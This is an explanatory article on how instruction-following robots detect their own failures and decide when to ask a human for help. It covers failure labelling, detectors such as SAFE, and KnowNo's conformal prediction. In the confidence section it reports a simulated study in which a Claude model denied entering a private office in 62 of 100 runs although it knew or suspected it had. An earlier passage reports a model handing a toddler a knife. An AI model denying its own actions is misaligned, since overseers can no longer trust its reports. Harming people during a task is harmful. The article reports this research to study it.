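# How robots detect their own failures and decide when to ask humans for help

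## Robots, failures and requests for help

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language will sometimes fail by dropping things, picking up the wrong thing, or doing something nobody asked for. Engineers try to make these failures rarer and to limit the harm by keeping a person within reach, so that the robot works alone while the task goes well and turns to a human when it does not. The robot must therefore be able to detect its own failures, ideally before they do damage, and send a *help request*, which is a message that asks a human for information, a choice, a confirmation or a takeover. It may ask so often that the person might as well do the job, or it may fail confidently without asking, and reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other.

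*“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations*, published by the German science news service idw in November 2026, describes a robot from the Technical University of Munich that stops and waits for a person when its software rates a situation as beyond the robot's abilities.

The running example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The wrong choice could damage the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this scene to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help before it acts.

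### From instruction to movement

Several layers of software lie between the sentence and the moving arm. The perception layer supplies camera images, joint positions and, on some robots, the forces at the wrist. In Ren and colleagues' design, an object detector can turn the image into text, so the next layer receives a list such as "plastic bowl, metal bowl, microwave" instead of the image.

That next layer, the planner, breaks the request into steps: open the door, pick up a bowl, put it inside, close the door. It is usually built around a large language model or a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Google researchers tried this in April 2022 with a system called SayCan. Williams recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that the language model contributed general knowledge, such as that a placemat makes a poor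 rag, but other software had to produce the movements.

A robot's *policy* is a learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. Many current robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how this worked in Google's RT-2, the first VLA. The model received an image and a request and output a row of numbers for the gripper's target position, its rotation and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times for one task.

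Later VLAs predict further ahead. At time $t$ the policy outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements:

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

In the notation of *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for vision-language-action models (VLAs), the policy predicts $H$ movements at a time, and the robot carries out the first $H'$ before the policy predicts again from a new observation. Until then, the arm follows a plan based on the old observation. If a bowl it is reaching for rolls away, the gripper closes where the bowl used to be.

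Designers divide the work between layers differently. *τ0-VLA* (2026) defines a hierarchical VLA as one with a high-level policy that picks the current subtask and a low-level policy that works out how to execute it. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a common stack for humanoid robots, with a VLM on top, a VLA in the middle and a motion controller underneath, and then remove the VLA. In their kitchen, OpenAI's Astra model calls ready-made skills such as "pick" or "open drawer" and receives a report on how each one went. Astra can also set gripper positions itself, though Williams notes that it pauses for seconds at a time to work out the next movement.

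### How the bowl task goes wrong

A robot can fail because of the instruction it is given. If there are two bowls, "the bowl" is ambiguous, and a camera can't show which one the speaker meant. Wording matters even when the meaning is clear. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Cui (2026) found that a vision-language-action model (VLA) called π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove", but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

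Even when the speaker specifies which bowl, the policy may still reach for the other one. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested VLAs on a real arm in 2,892 runs, where a *run* is one attempt at one task from start to end. The instructions identified objects by features such as state, size or position. When the pairing of description and object was new to the policies, the three that completed the full protocol succeeded in 41% to 52% of runs. The researchers then repeated 120 of the scenes with instructions that named the target outright, and success rose by 28 to 40 percentage points. The policies could evidently make the movement but had trouble matching the description to the object. When an instruction asked for, say, the upside-down one of two white cups, 75 of 77 failures came from reaching for the other object of the same kind.

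The same tests included instructions that nothing on the table could satisfy. In two of the tasks, each of the three policies moved anyway in all 20 of its runs per task, which suggests that they would be unlikely to ask for help.

General-purpose models misread scenes too. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models by having them control a simulated robot in everyday situations. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although the models nearly always behaved well when the same situations were presented as text. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in a home.

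Physical errors also cause failures. A misalignment of less than a centimetre can make the gripper miss the object, according to *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025). *Failing Forward* (2026) attributed 63.0% of 424 failed attempts by a VLA to a failed grasp, 22.6% to no attempt at any action, and only 5.2% to the wrong object. *APT* (2026) found nearly the opposite in a test that chained several tasks together. π0.5 failed all 20 trials there because of language errors. In 12 it performed the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong moment, and in 8 it went for the wrong target. The mix of failures depends heavily on the task and the policy, so a detector tuned to bad grasps could miss most failures in other settings.

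A robot can also get stuck without dropping anything. It may freeze in front of a microwave, or keep reaching for the handle and missing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared two warning signals and found that one detected rapid, jerky motion well, while the other was better at detecting endless retries.

*FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by their remedy. In a target failure, the policy heads for the wrong object before it has grasped anything, and the software must identify the object again. In an execution failure, the target is right, but the arm must retry the grasp or the placement. If a target failure is mistaken for an execution failure, the retry only makes the robot more likely to deliver the wrong object.

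A failure is hardest to detect when the robot's motion looks normal. For example, a robot might grip a metal bowl cleanly, set it in the microwave, shut the door and report the task as complete.

### Counting the outcomes

Most detectors compute a *failure score* during the run, a number that should rise when the robot is failing. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an *alarm*. We assume for now that the robot asks for help whenever there is an alarm, and only then. Each run then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the robot asked and whether it would have failed if left alone. Here are the outcomes for 100 imagined runs of the bowl task, 30 of which would have failed.

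| | Would have succeeded alone (70) | Would have failed alone (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 7 needless requests | 24 useful requests |
| Robot does not ask | 63 undisturbed successes | 6 silent failures |

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs in which an alarm sounds, here 7 of 70, or 10%. The *detection rate* is the share of failed runs in which an alarm sounds, here 24 of 30, or 80%. A *silent failure* is a failed run with no alarm and no help request; the table has six. In this tally, an alarm counts as a detection even if it comes after the failure onset, the moment the decisive mistake becomes apparent, and the bowl has already broken.

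When a human steps in, it is hard to tell whether the robot would have failed, because the intervention changes the outcome. Researchers therefore often work from recordings. *SAFE*, for example, labels each recorded run as a success or a failure and checks how the score changed during the run.

If the policy improves while the detector's error rates stay the same, the person helping gets fewer requests, but a larger share of them are needless. When only 10 runs in 100 would fail, the detector catches 8 failures and misses 2, but it also interrupts 9 of the 90 good runs. More than half of all requests are then needless, compared with under a quarter in the original table.

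Lowering the failure-score threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms, so a single pair of detection and false-alarm rates describes a detector at only one threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 1 means the score separates failed and successful runs perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

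### Why confidence is not a probability of success

A language model planner assigns a probability to each candidate step, and a user can also ask the model how sure it is. Both numbers resemble failure scores, but they are probabilities of success only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that nine in ten of the steps given 0.9 turn out to be right. Ren and colleagues treat the planner's confidence as uncalibrated from the outset, because language models produce plausible but false output with high confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated planner would give only the chance that "pick up the plastic bowl" is the right step, not the chance that the gripper will slip.

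Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write their movements as tokens, the units in which language models produce text, and assign each token a probability. *SAFE* turned these probabilities into failure scores in four ways. For a VLA called OpenVLA, the best of the four reached a ROC-AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A small detector that reads the same model's internal activations reached 0.73. Both results are for tasks that were new to the detector. The activations therefore contained information about failure that the token probabilities mostly lacked.

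In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had six open VLMs diagnose simulated robot failures and state their confidence. The stated confidence carried no information about whether the diagnosis was correct. Some models chose "cannot be determined" in 78% to 100% of cases, but this apparent caution sometimes depended on where the option appeared in the list. When the researchers moved it from the bottom to the top, the rate fell to between 0% and 6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they tested this way. These were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better at diagnosis, but their reports need checking too. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

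A single confidence number also combines kinds of uncertainty that need different remedies. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A policy trained only on opaque bowls may fumble a glass one, and demonstrations with glass bowls would help. More data can't remove chance variation, such as a wet bowl slipping on some tries and not on others. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, make a related distinction for programs that may decline to answer, between *novelty rejection*, for inputs unlike the training data, and *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs that more than one answer fits. "The bowl" is ambiguous in this sense. Even a thousand recordings of other people's requests wouldn't show which bowl this speaker wants, but asking one question would. The Munich group retrains its robot on the situations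 where it was unsure and reports up to 20% less training. This retraining should help with glass bowls but do little for wet ones, because they slip by chance.

### Where the idea came from

Machines that decline to answer are older than robots that ask. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of badly printed characters as a decision problem and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rate of refusal. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the two rates relate in general. The resulting rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates, is short. Let an error cost 1, a refusal cost $\lambda$, and let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest answer. Answering has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the machine should refuse whenever

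$$p < 1-\lambda.$$

Suppose the plastic bowl has probability $p = 0.6$ of being the right one, and asking a question is a tenth as bad as choosing the wrong bowl. The robot should ask, because $p$ is below 0.9. This rule is optimal only if $p$ is a true probability, and a present-day model's confidence usually isn't.

Chow's machine could refuse, but it could not ask anyone a question. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) proposed a remotely driven vehicle that makes requests of its operator and treats the operator as an imprecise and limited source of information, much like a noisy sensor. In *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), eight volunteers used a handheld computer to drive such a robot around a cluttered laboratory. The robot asked questions such as "Can I drive through?" and attached a camera image. When the battery voltage wavered, it kept repeating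 its question about low power. One volunteer compared the questions to spam and ignored them, and another set a temperature limit very high so that the robot would stop bothering her.

Later systems limited how often they asked questions. Stefanie Tellex and colleagues built a robot that estimated how certain it was about which object a person wanted. If it was highly certain, it handed over the object. Otherwise, it hovered its gripper over its best guess and asked "this one?", as the World Economic Forum reported in *This algorithm lets robots ask you a question if you've confused them* (2017).

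In all of this work, people decided beforehand what the machine could be unsure about: which character, which wrench, how much battery. Learned policies come without such a list. Nobody wrote the rules by which a VLA grasps a bowl, so there is no list of the ways those rules can fail. Learned policies also constantly meet unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* reports VLA success rates of 80% to 90% on tasks from their training and 30% to 60% on others.

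### An alarm is not yet a question

Detecting a problem and deciding to ask for help are separate steps, and a robot can be good at one and bad at the other. After an alarm, it might stop, back up and retry, check another sensor, or call someone. The table above counts every alarm as a request for help.

In the grasp failures that Pathak and Krishna simulated, the object slipped because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slick. A classifier that used the robot's force readings identified the cause with an accuracy of 0.99, while no method that used camera images got above 0.55. A robot in that position should check its wrist sensor before it asks a person, though different hardware can shift this balance. The gripper that Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built for *Pixel* has soft fingers that visibly deform in the wrist camera's view, so the camera's images carry some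 information about force. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, one answer from a simulated human who was right 80% of the time raised the vision-language models' accuracy to between 0.70 and 0.81. But the models asked about as often when the penalty for asking was high as when it was low.

A robot may also need to ask for help before its failure detector has flagged anything. If someone asks for the bowl and there are two on the counter, the robot should ask which one before it moves its arm. At that point nothing has gone wrong, so a failure score has nothing to detect.

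## Defining failure and recording runs to learn from

Before training or testing a failure detector, someone has to decide which runs failed and when each failure began. The easiest label to collect is a single verdict at the end of the run, the only kind *SAFE* used to train its detector. A simulator can check whether, for example, a bowl is in the microwave, and a person can usually tell from the last frame of the video.

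An end-of-run label doesn't show when things went wrong, so researchers mark the *failure onset*. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which the mistake behind the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, the onset is the moment a human operator would step in. If the robot behaves sensibly but too slowly, the onset is the end of the run.

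### A bowl dropped at second 6

In a 20-second run, the robot might reach for the bowl, grip it and lift it, then drop it at second 6. The bowl breaks, but the arm carries on for another 14 seconds, moving the empty gripper to the microwave and opening the gripper there. A detector that learns from this run needs a label for each moment, and researchers have assigned these labels in at least five ways.

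| Labelling scheme | 0 to 3.6 s | 3.6 to 6 s | 6 to 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | failure | failure | failure |
| From the onset | normal | normal | failure |
| Short window and aftermath | normal | failure | failure |
| Short window only | normal | failure | left out |
| Everything before the onset | failure | failure | left out |

Labelling the whole run as a failure makes the first six seconds examples of failure, although the same reach and grip appear in successful runs as examples of normal behaviour. In the other 14 seconds, the arm has no bowl, so the detector mostly learns what a run looks like after it has failed. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) therefore labels failure only from the onset.

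Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep the cheap end-of-run labels and have the detector find the onset itself. Their training has two parts. One pushes the highest failure score in each failed run above the highest score in successful runs, wherever those peaks fall. The other takes the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as a provisional onset,

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \arg\max_t\,(s_t - s_{t-1}),$$

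where $s_t$ is the failure score at time $t$, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. In the bowl run, the sharpest rise should settle near second 6. This detector beat one trained with whole-run labels by about 19 percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The onset part was of little use alone: for OpenVLA it reached 0.58, where chance is 0.5, presumably because the sharpest rise of a score that does not yet track failure could fall anywhere.

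Podolinsky and colleagues treat the first six seconds differently. They argue that a detector meant to predict failures should be trained on what precedes them, so they label everything up to the onset as failure and discard the aftermath. They tested this with a detector called VLA-TuG on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The three other labeling schemes they tried there (all but "from the onset") lowered their measure of early detection by 24% to 50% on average, and the one with a short window and the aftermath did worst. On a smaller benchmark, LIBERO-10, most of the differences could have been due to chance.

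Ma and colleagues want to detect whether the robot is failing now, while Podolinsky and colleagues want to predict whether it will fail. Labelling the first six seconds as failure helps only if something in them, such as a poor grip or an awkward layout, already predicts the drop; otherwise the label is noise.

The onset also determines whether an alarm came in time. The *early detection rate* is the share of failed runs in which the alarm sounds at or before the onset. An alarm at second 5 counts as early, and the robot can still put the bowl down. An alarm at second 9 counts only towards the ordinary detection rate. A detector that always sounded the alarm three seconds after a drop could have a detection rate of 100% and an early detection rate of zero.

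The start of a failure is rarely as clear as when a bowl breaks. A robot that freezes may recover or stay stuck, and one that keeps missing a grasp has no single moment of failure. The annotators for *SAFE* marked such failures as starting after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had retried a few times. They annotated only failed runs, while Ma and colleagues also annotated successful runs in which the robot went wrong and recovered. In their labels, a fumbled grasp counts as failure until the robot fixes it.

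These judgements can move an onset by a second or two. Podolinsky and colleagues tested the effect by shifting all their onsets later and recomputing the results. On LIBERO-X, the ranking of detectors stayed the same. On a real robot, where VLA-TuG led by about one point, a one-second shift put another detector ahead.

### How fast each kind of failure must be caught

*Erratic movement* leaves the least time to react. The arm swings or jerks without advancing the task, as Ma and colleagues often saw with a VLA called π0-FAST. The arm can hit something within one action chunk, so the alarm should come before the robot executes the chunk. Podolinsky and colleagues' real arm began a new chunk every 0.12 seconds.

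When a robot shows a *steady lack of progress*, the detector can usually wait a few seconds before asking for help. In Ma and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA tended to freeze, while π0, the predecessor of π0.5, tended to repeat failed grasps. Waiting does little harm in these cases, and it spares the human a request if the robot recovers by itself.

*Confident completion of the wrong task* must be caught before the robot does something it can't undo. If the robot is reaching for the metal bowl, it is best to stop it before the gripper closes, and at the latest before the microwave starts. This may leave only a few seconds. In 1,258 failed LIBERO-X runs by GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, acting on the wrong object was the most common failure, at 37%. It also began the earliest, at 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 15.5 seconds for getting stuck.

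The last kind is *harm despite completing the task*. The bowl reaches the microwave, but on the way the robot's elbow sweeps a glass off the counter. An alarm is useful only before the contact. Labels also miss this kind most easily, because a check that tests only whether the bowl is in the microwave will record a success, and the detector will then learn the sweep as normal behaviour. Podolinsky and colleagues' ten failure categories include knocking objects over, but they assign categories only to failed runs. Anyone who wants a detector to catch this harm has to define success so that a run succeeds only if the bowl is in the microwave and nothing else is broken.

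### An unfamiliar scene is not yet a failure

Failure takes work to define, and a simpler option is to raise an alarm whenever the robot meets something new. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, building detectors that learn only from successful runs and flag departures from them. They wanted to avoid the expense of collecting failures, and they doubted that any collection would cover future ones.

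Xu and colleagues then changed the scene. One robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training on white and grey ones, and another had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. Some detectors, using thresholds from familiar scenes, flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The researchers add that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. Whether the alarms were false depends partly on how strictly one defines success.

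An *out-of-distribution input* is an input unlike those the policy was trained on. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge such inputs by their effect on the whole robot. Its example is a delivery drone whose camera software overlooks things it never saw in training. The flight will probably continue safely if the software overlooks a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, but the drone may crash if it overlooks a nearby tree. Because the perception error is the same, a monitor that examines only the perception software cannot determine how much the error matters.

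How long errors last also matters. A drone may survive a single missed frame, but one trained on daytime images may make errors all night. Even in familiar conditions, a model can fail on inputs that come from the same source as its training data but were rare in it.

Pots, pans and clothes differ from one home to the next, as Sinha and colleagues point out, so a household robot that treated novelty as failure would ask for help almost constantly. A purple bowl may be unlike any in the training data, but the robot doesn't need help if its gripper holds the bowl securely.

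### Where failed runs come from

The most direct way to collect failures is to run the robot until it has failed enough times. This yields the policy's natural mix of failures, but it takes more runs as the policy improves. *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 real tasks. Collecting 30 failures takes about 60 runs if the policy fails half the time, but about 1,500 if it fails 2% of the time. *SAFE* dropped a simulated task, picking up a Coke can, because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Robots that reset the scene themselves save labour, and Xu and colleagues cite a project that collected about 2,000 runs this way in roughly two hours.

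Researchers can also provoke failures. Podolinsky and colleagues obstructed the main camera's view in half of their LIBERO-10 runs; π0.5 failed in 110 of 500 runs and GR00T in 169 of 500. Xu and colleagues raised a simulated camera by 10 cm mid-run, and pulled at a towel while a real robot was folding it. A detector could learn to recognise the obstructed camera instead of the failure, so the recordings should include successes under the same disturbance. Sinha and colleagues call such changes rudimentary and want tests closer to the failures that a mature robot would meet.

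A third option is to perturb demonstrations. For example, a researcher edits a recording of a successful run so that the gripper opens at second 6, then replays it in a simulator. This takes little effort and shows exactly when the mistake begins. However, it covers only mistakes that a person thought of, and the policy did not produce them. A detector that reads the policy's internal activations would learn little about how those activations look when the policy itself goes wrong.

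Simulation makes this work easier, but it can produce misleading results. The LIBERO simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds and lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector could separate failures from successes perfectly just by measuring how long each run lasted. *SAFE* removes this advantage by scoring every run only up to the length of the task's shortest run.

Simulated failures may also differ from those of real robots. Of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X, 37% involved the wrong object and 9% were failed grasps. On Podolinsky and colleagues' real arm, the figures were 1% and 57%. The tasks differed too, so simulation is not the only possible cause, but training a detector on the simulated runs would have meant training it mostly on mistakes that the real arm seldom made.

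When people supervise robots at work, their takeovers can serve as failure labels. Each takeover marks when a person judged that the robot needed help, which is close to the definition of failure onset, and recording it takes no extra work. But the mark lags behind the mistake by the supervisor's reaction time, and a nervous supervisor will interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Recordings of uninterrupted runs avoid both problems, though they require letting every failure run to its end.

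### Who marks the onset

Marking onsets by hand means going through videos frame by frame. Ma and colleagues reduced the work by labelling only 15% of the runs from their training tasks. They first trained a detector on rough automatic labels, then picked the runs on which it was most uncertain to label by hand. For π0 on new tasks, the final detector separated failing moments from normal ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 when they picked the runs at random.

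Podolinsky and colleagues used a vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to annotate failed runs. The model first identifies the type of failure and its approximate time from the full video. It then uses a slowed clip around that time to narrow the onset to one frame. In a third pass, it describes what the robot is doing in each three-second stretch. Annotation cost about one cent per failed run and under $50 in total.

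At that price, the cost of labels is no longer a good reason to train on end-of-run verdicts alone, but the labels may still be inaccurate. Labeling a recorded run is easier than monitoring a live one because the model can use how the run ends, but it may still miss a slight slip of the grip. If the same model labels both the training runs and the test runs, the detector can learn to miss the same slips, and the test will not reveal the problem. Checking against a sample of onsets marked by people would reveal it.

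### Dividing the runs

Podolinsky and colleagues divide the runs of each familiar task into four parts. They train the detector on 65% of them and use another 15%, the validation set, to choose its best version. A further 10% form the *calibration set*, the labelled past cases from which they compute the alarm threshold, and the last 10% are for testing. Each run must stay whole within one part, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, and a detector tested on frames close to those it trained on could score well from memory. Splitting the runs causes the most trouble when there are few of them. On the real arm, the calibration set held only 12 to 14 successful runs, and one false alarm in 12 is a rate of 8%.

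Researchers also hold back entire tasks from the detector's training. Tasks that supplied training runs for the detector are called *seen tasks*, and the rest are *unseen tasks*. The policy may still have been trained on the unseen tasks, as were the policies that *SAFE* monitored on the LIBERO benchmark. *SAFE* held back three of the ten tasks, while Ma and colleagues trained on three and tested on the other seven.

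"Unseen" tests also differ in how new they are to the detector. Podolinsky and colleagues held back individual tasks, then combinations of familiar elements, and finally whole skills such as pushing a button. They averaged the early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. VLA-TuG averaged 68% on seen tasks, 40% on new tasks and 39% on new skills. Their version of a *SAFE* detector also averaged 40% on new tasks but only 30% on new skills. In *SAFE*'s own tests on a real arm, the best detector's ROC-AUC dropped from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones.

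## Asking before acting when an instruction is unclear

A VLA normally starts moving no matter what instruction it gets. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained VLAs in simulation with an empty instruction. All six moved in every episode, and five often completed a task that nobody had specified. *Leap-VLA* (2026) attributes this to the training data, which consist entirely of successful demonstrations. The data include no instructions that the policy can't carry out, so it never learns to stay still.

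In most work on clarifying questions, the planner therefore decides whether to ask, since it handles the instruction before the arm moves. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced with the two-bowl example, turns the planner's choice into a multiple-choice question. It then uses past cases to determine how sure the planner must be for the robot to act without help.

### Planning as multiple choice

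KnowNo gives a language model a list of the objects on the counter, the person's request and a few worked examples. The model writes four different next steps, A to D. The software adds a fifth, E, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order because language models tend to favour some letters over others. It then asks the model to name the correct option with a single letter. The probability that the model assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. For "place the bowl in the microwave", the scores might look like this:

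| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.58 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.06 |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.02 |

Scoring letters avoids two problems with scoring whole sentences. Longer sentences score lower because a language model multiplies the probabilities of a sentence's parts, and two wordings of the same step split the probability between them. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences for instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot kept about four options out of five on average and asked for help every time. With letters, it kept about two and asked in 79% of cases.

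### Setting the cutoff from past cases

The planner now needs a cutoff to separate the options worth considering from the rest. *Conformal prediction* uses past labelled cases to set a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate on new cases of the same kind. KnowNo uses *split* conformal prediction, which computes the cutoff from cases that weren't used to train the model.

The researchers first collect $N$ scenes as a calibration set, have the model write and score the options for each, and label the right one. For each scene $x_i$ with right option $y_i$ they compute a *nonconformity score*,

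$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the score that the model gave to the right option. The result is close to 0 if the model strongly favoured the right option and close to 1 if it nearly ruled it out. The researchers sort these numbers from smallest to largest and pick the one in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 calibration cases and a 15% error target, $401 \times 0.85 = 340.85$, so they take the 341st smallest score. Call it $\hat q$. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that scores at least $1-\hat q$, and these options form the *prediction set*:

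$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q \,\}.$$

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.75, which puts the cutoff at 0.25. Only the plastic bowl, at 0.58, and the metal bowl, at 0.30, score above it, so the set has two members and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given that option 0.93. The set would then have one member, and the robot would go ahead.

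### Why the guarantee holds

The method relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set, so that their order carries no information. Under this assumption, a new scene's nonconformity score is equally likely to take any rank among the 401 scores. It is among the 341 lowest with probability 341/401, just over 85%, and in those cases the right option clears the cutoff. The robot then acts on that option if it is the only one left, and otherwise shows it to the person, who picks it.

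This argument holds even for a bad model, which only makes the robot ask more often. In an office kitchen test, Ren and colleagues ran the planning part with two language models. With Google's PaLM 2, 87% of plans were right and the robot asked for help in 67% of cases. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, just as many plans were right, but the robot had to ask in 86% of cases.

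The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected, and a real robot gets only one. If those 400 scenes happened to be easy, the cutoff will be too strict and will exclude the right option too often. For a fixed calibration set, the true coverage (the share of new cases whose prediction set contains the right option) follows a known distribution,

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(N+1-v,\; v), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat\epsilon \rfloor,$$

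where $\hat\epsilon$ is the error target used to compute the cutoff. With 400 cases and $\hat\epsilon = 0.15$, the unluckiest 1% of calibration sets give a coverage below about 81%.

Ren and colleagues therefore lower the working error target $\hat\epsilon$ until 99% of calibration sets would give at least 85%. For 400 cases, the target falls to about 11%, and the cutoff moves from the 341st smallest score to the 357th. The guarantee then applies to the calibration set the robot has, but more options pass the cutoff, so the robot asks more questions.

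Tasks with several steps need a further change. If each of three steps had an independent 85% chance of including the right option, all three would include it in only 61% of tasks. The steps also depend on each other, because what the robot does first changes what it sees next. Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating the whole task as one calibration case, with the score of its weakest step:

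$$\hat f(\bar x)_{\bar y} = \min_t \hat f(x^t)_{y^t}.$$

If the weakest step clears the cutoff, every other step does too. So the robot can apply the same cutoff to each step without knowing what comes later, and the guarantee covers the whole task. Labelling 400 sequences of steps took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single steps.

### What the questions achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo and other methods in simulation, where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on instructions that were vague about a name, a position or a number. They ran 200 trials per method in each of these three settings, with a success target of 85%, and KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It also asked for help more often when the instruction was more ambiguous, in 69% of cases with vague positions compared with 18% when only the name was vague ("receptacle" for a bowl).

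In the harder hardware test, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes, only some of which the planner knew. Over 50 trials with a success target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it always acted on its best guess. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials, so only about four trials needed no human help.

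Many of those questions were unavoidable, because no planner can deduce a stranger's preferences, such as whether they like peaches. A fairer comparison is with a simpler rule that adds options to the set, best first, until their scores sum to a chosen level. When Ren and colleagues tuned this rule to get as many plans right as KnowNo, it asked for help in every trial and at 72% of the steps. KnowNo therefore asked fewer questions, but this robot still needed someone beside it nearly all the time.

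### Where the guarantee can fail

KnowNo offers a guarantee about task completion, but its mathematics covers only whether the right option is in the set. Extending the guarantee to completed tasks requires several assumptions.

One assumption is that the options include the right action. When they don't, the person can supply the missing action if option E is in the set. Another assumption is that the person answers correctly, which people don't always do.

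Perception and movement must also work. The planner uses a list of objects and has no way to detect errors in it. In the food-sorting test, the object detector often confused items of similar dark colours, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting them in the same scene. They also stuck clear tape on the toy doughnut and waffle to give the suction gripper a smooth surface. In the office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. As a result, 76% of the tasks succeeded, which is roughly the product of the two rates.

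Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in a home. In the experiments, the same procedure generated the calibration and test scenes, whereas a household buys new dishes and has visitors who phrase things differently. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) found that VLA performance on the same physical task varied substantially with how people specified it. In its example, a robot can follow "Pick up the white mug and place it in the bin" but freezes when someone asks it to clear the table so they can work there. A calibration set of neat commands would not represent requests like the second one, so the 85% figure would no longer apply.

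Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over easy and hard cases. A robot could be right on nearly all clear instructions, do much worse on ambiguous ones and still meet its target. Lucky guesses also count towards the target. In one of Ren and colleagues' scenes, the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two. The prediction set contained only the top drawer, which happened to be the one the person meant, so the trial counts as a success. The researchers attribute the guess to the model's bias towards top drawers.

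### Which instructions deserve a question

Researchers disagree about whether the robot should ask about the two bowls at all. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one ambiguous and one clear, and sorts the ambiguous ones by what it takes to resolve them. If the choice depends on the person's preference, such as a glass or a ceramic mug, the robot should always ask. If common sense or safety settles it, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, the robot should mostly work it out itself.

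By that standard, a robot that knows metal doesn't belong in a microwave should take the plastic bowl without asking, and should ask only if there are two plastic bowls. Ren and colleagues wanted the robot to ask in the original scene. The same question can count as useful on one benchmark and needless on another, so published rates of needless questions are hard to compare.

On *AmbiK*, KnowNo and two related conformal methods mostly either never asked or always asked. Their prediction sets were usually about the same size for the ambiguous and clear versions of an instruction. Having the model label its own plan "certain" or "uncertain" worked better in most cases. Ivanova and colleagues also reran KnowNo on its original instructions and got results consistent with the published ones, so they suspect those instructions were too simple and uniform. *AmbiK* has longer instructions and more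 objects per scene.

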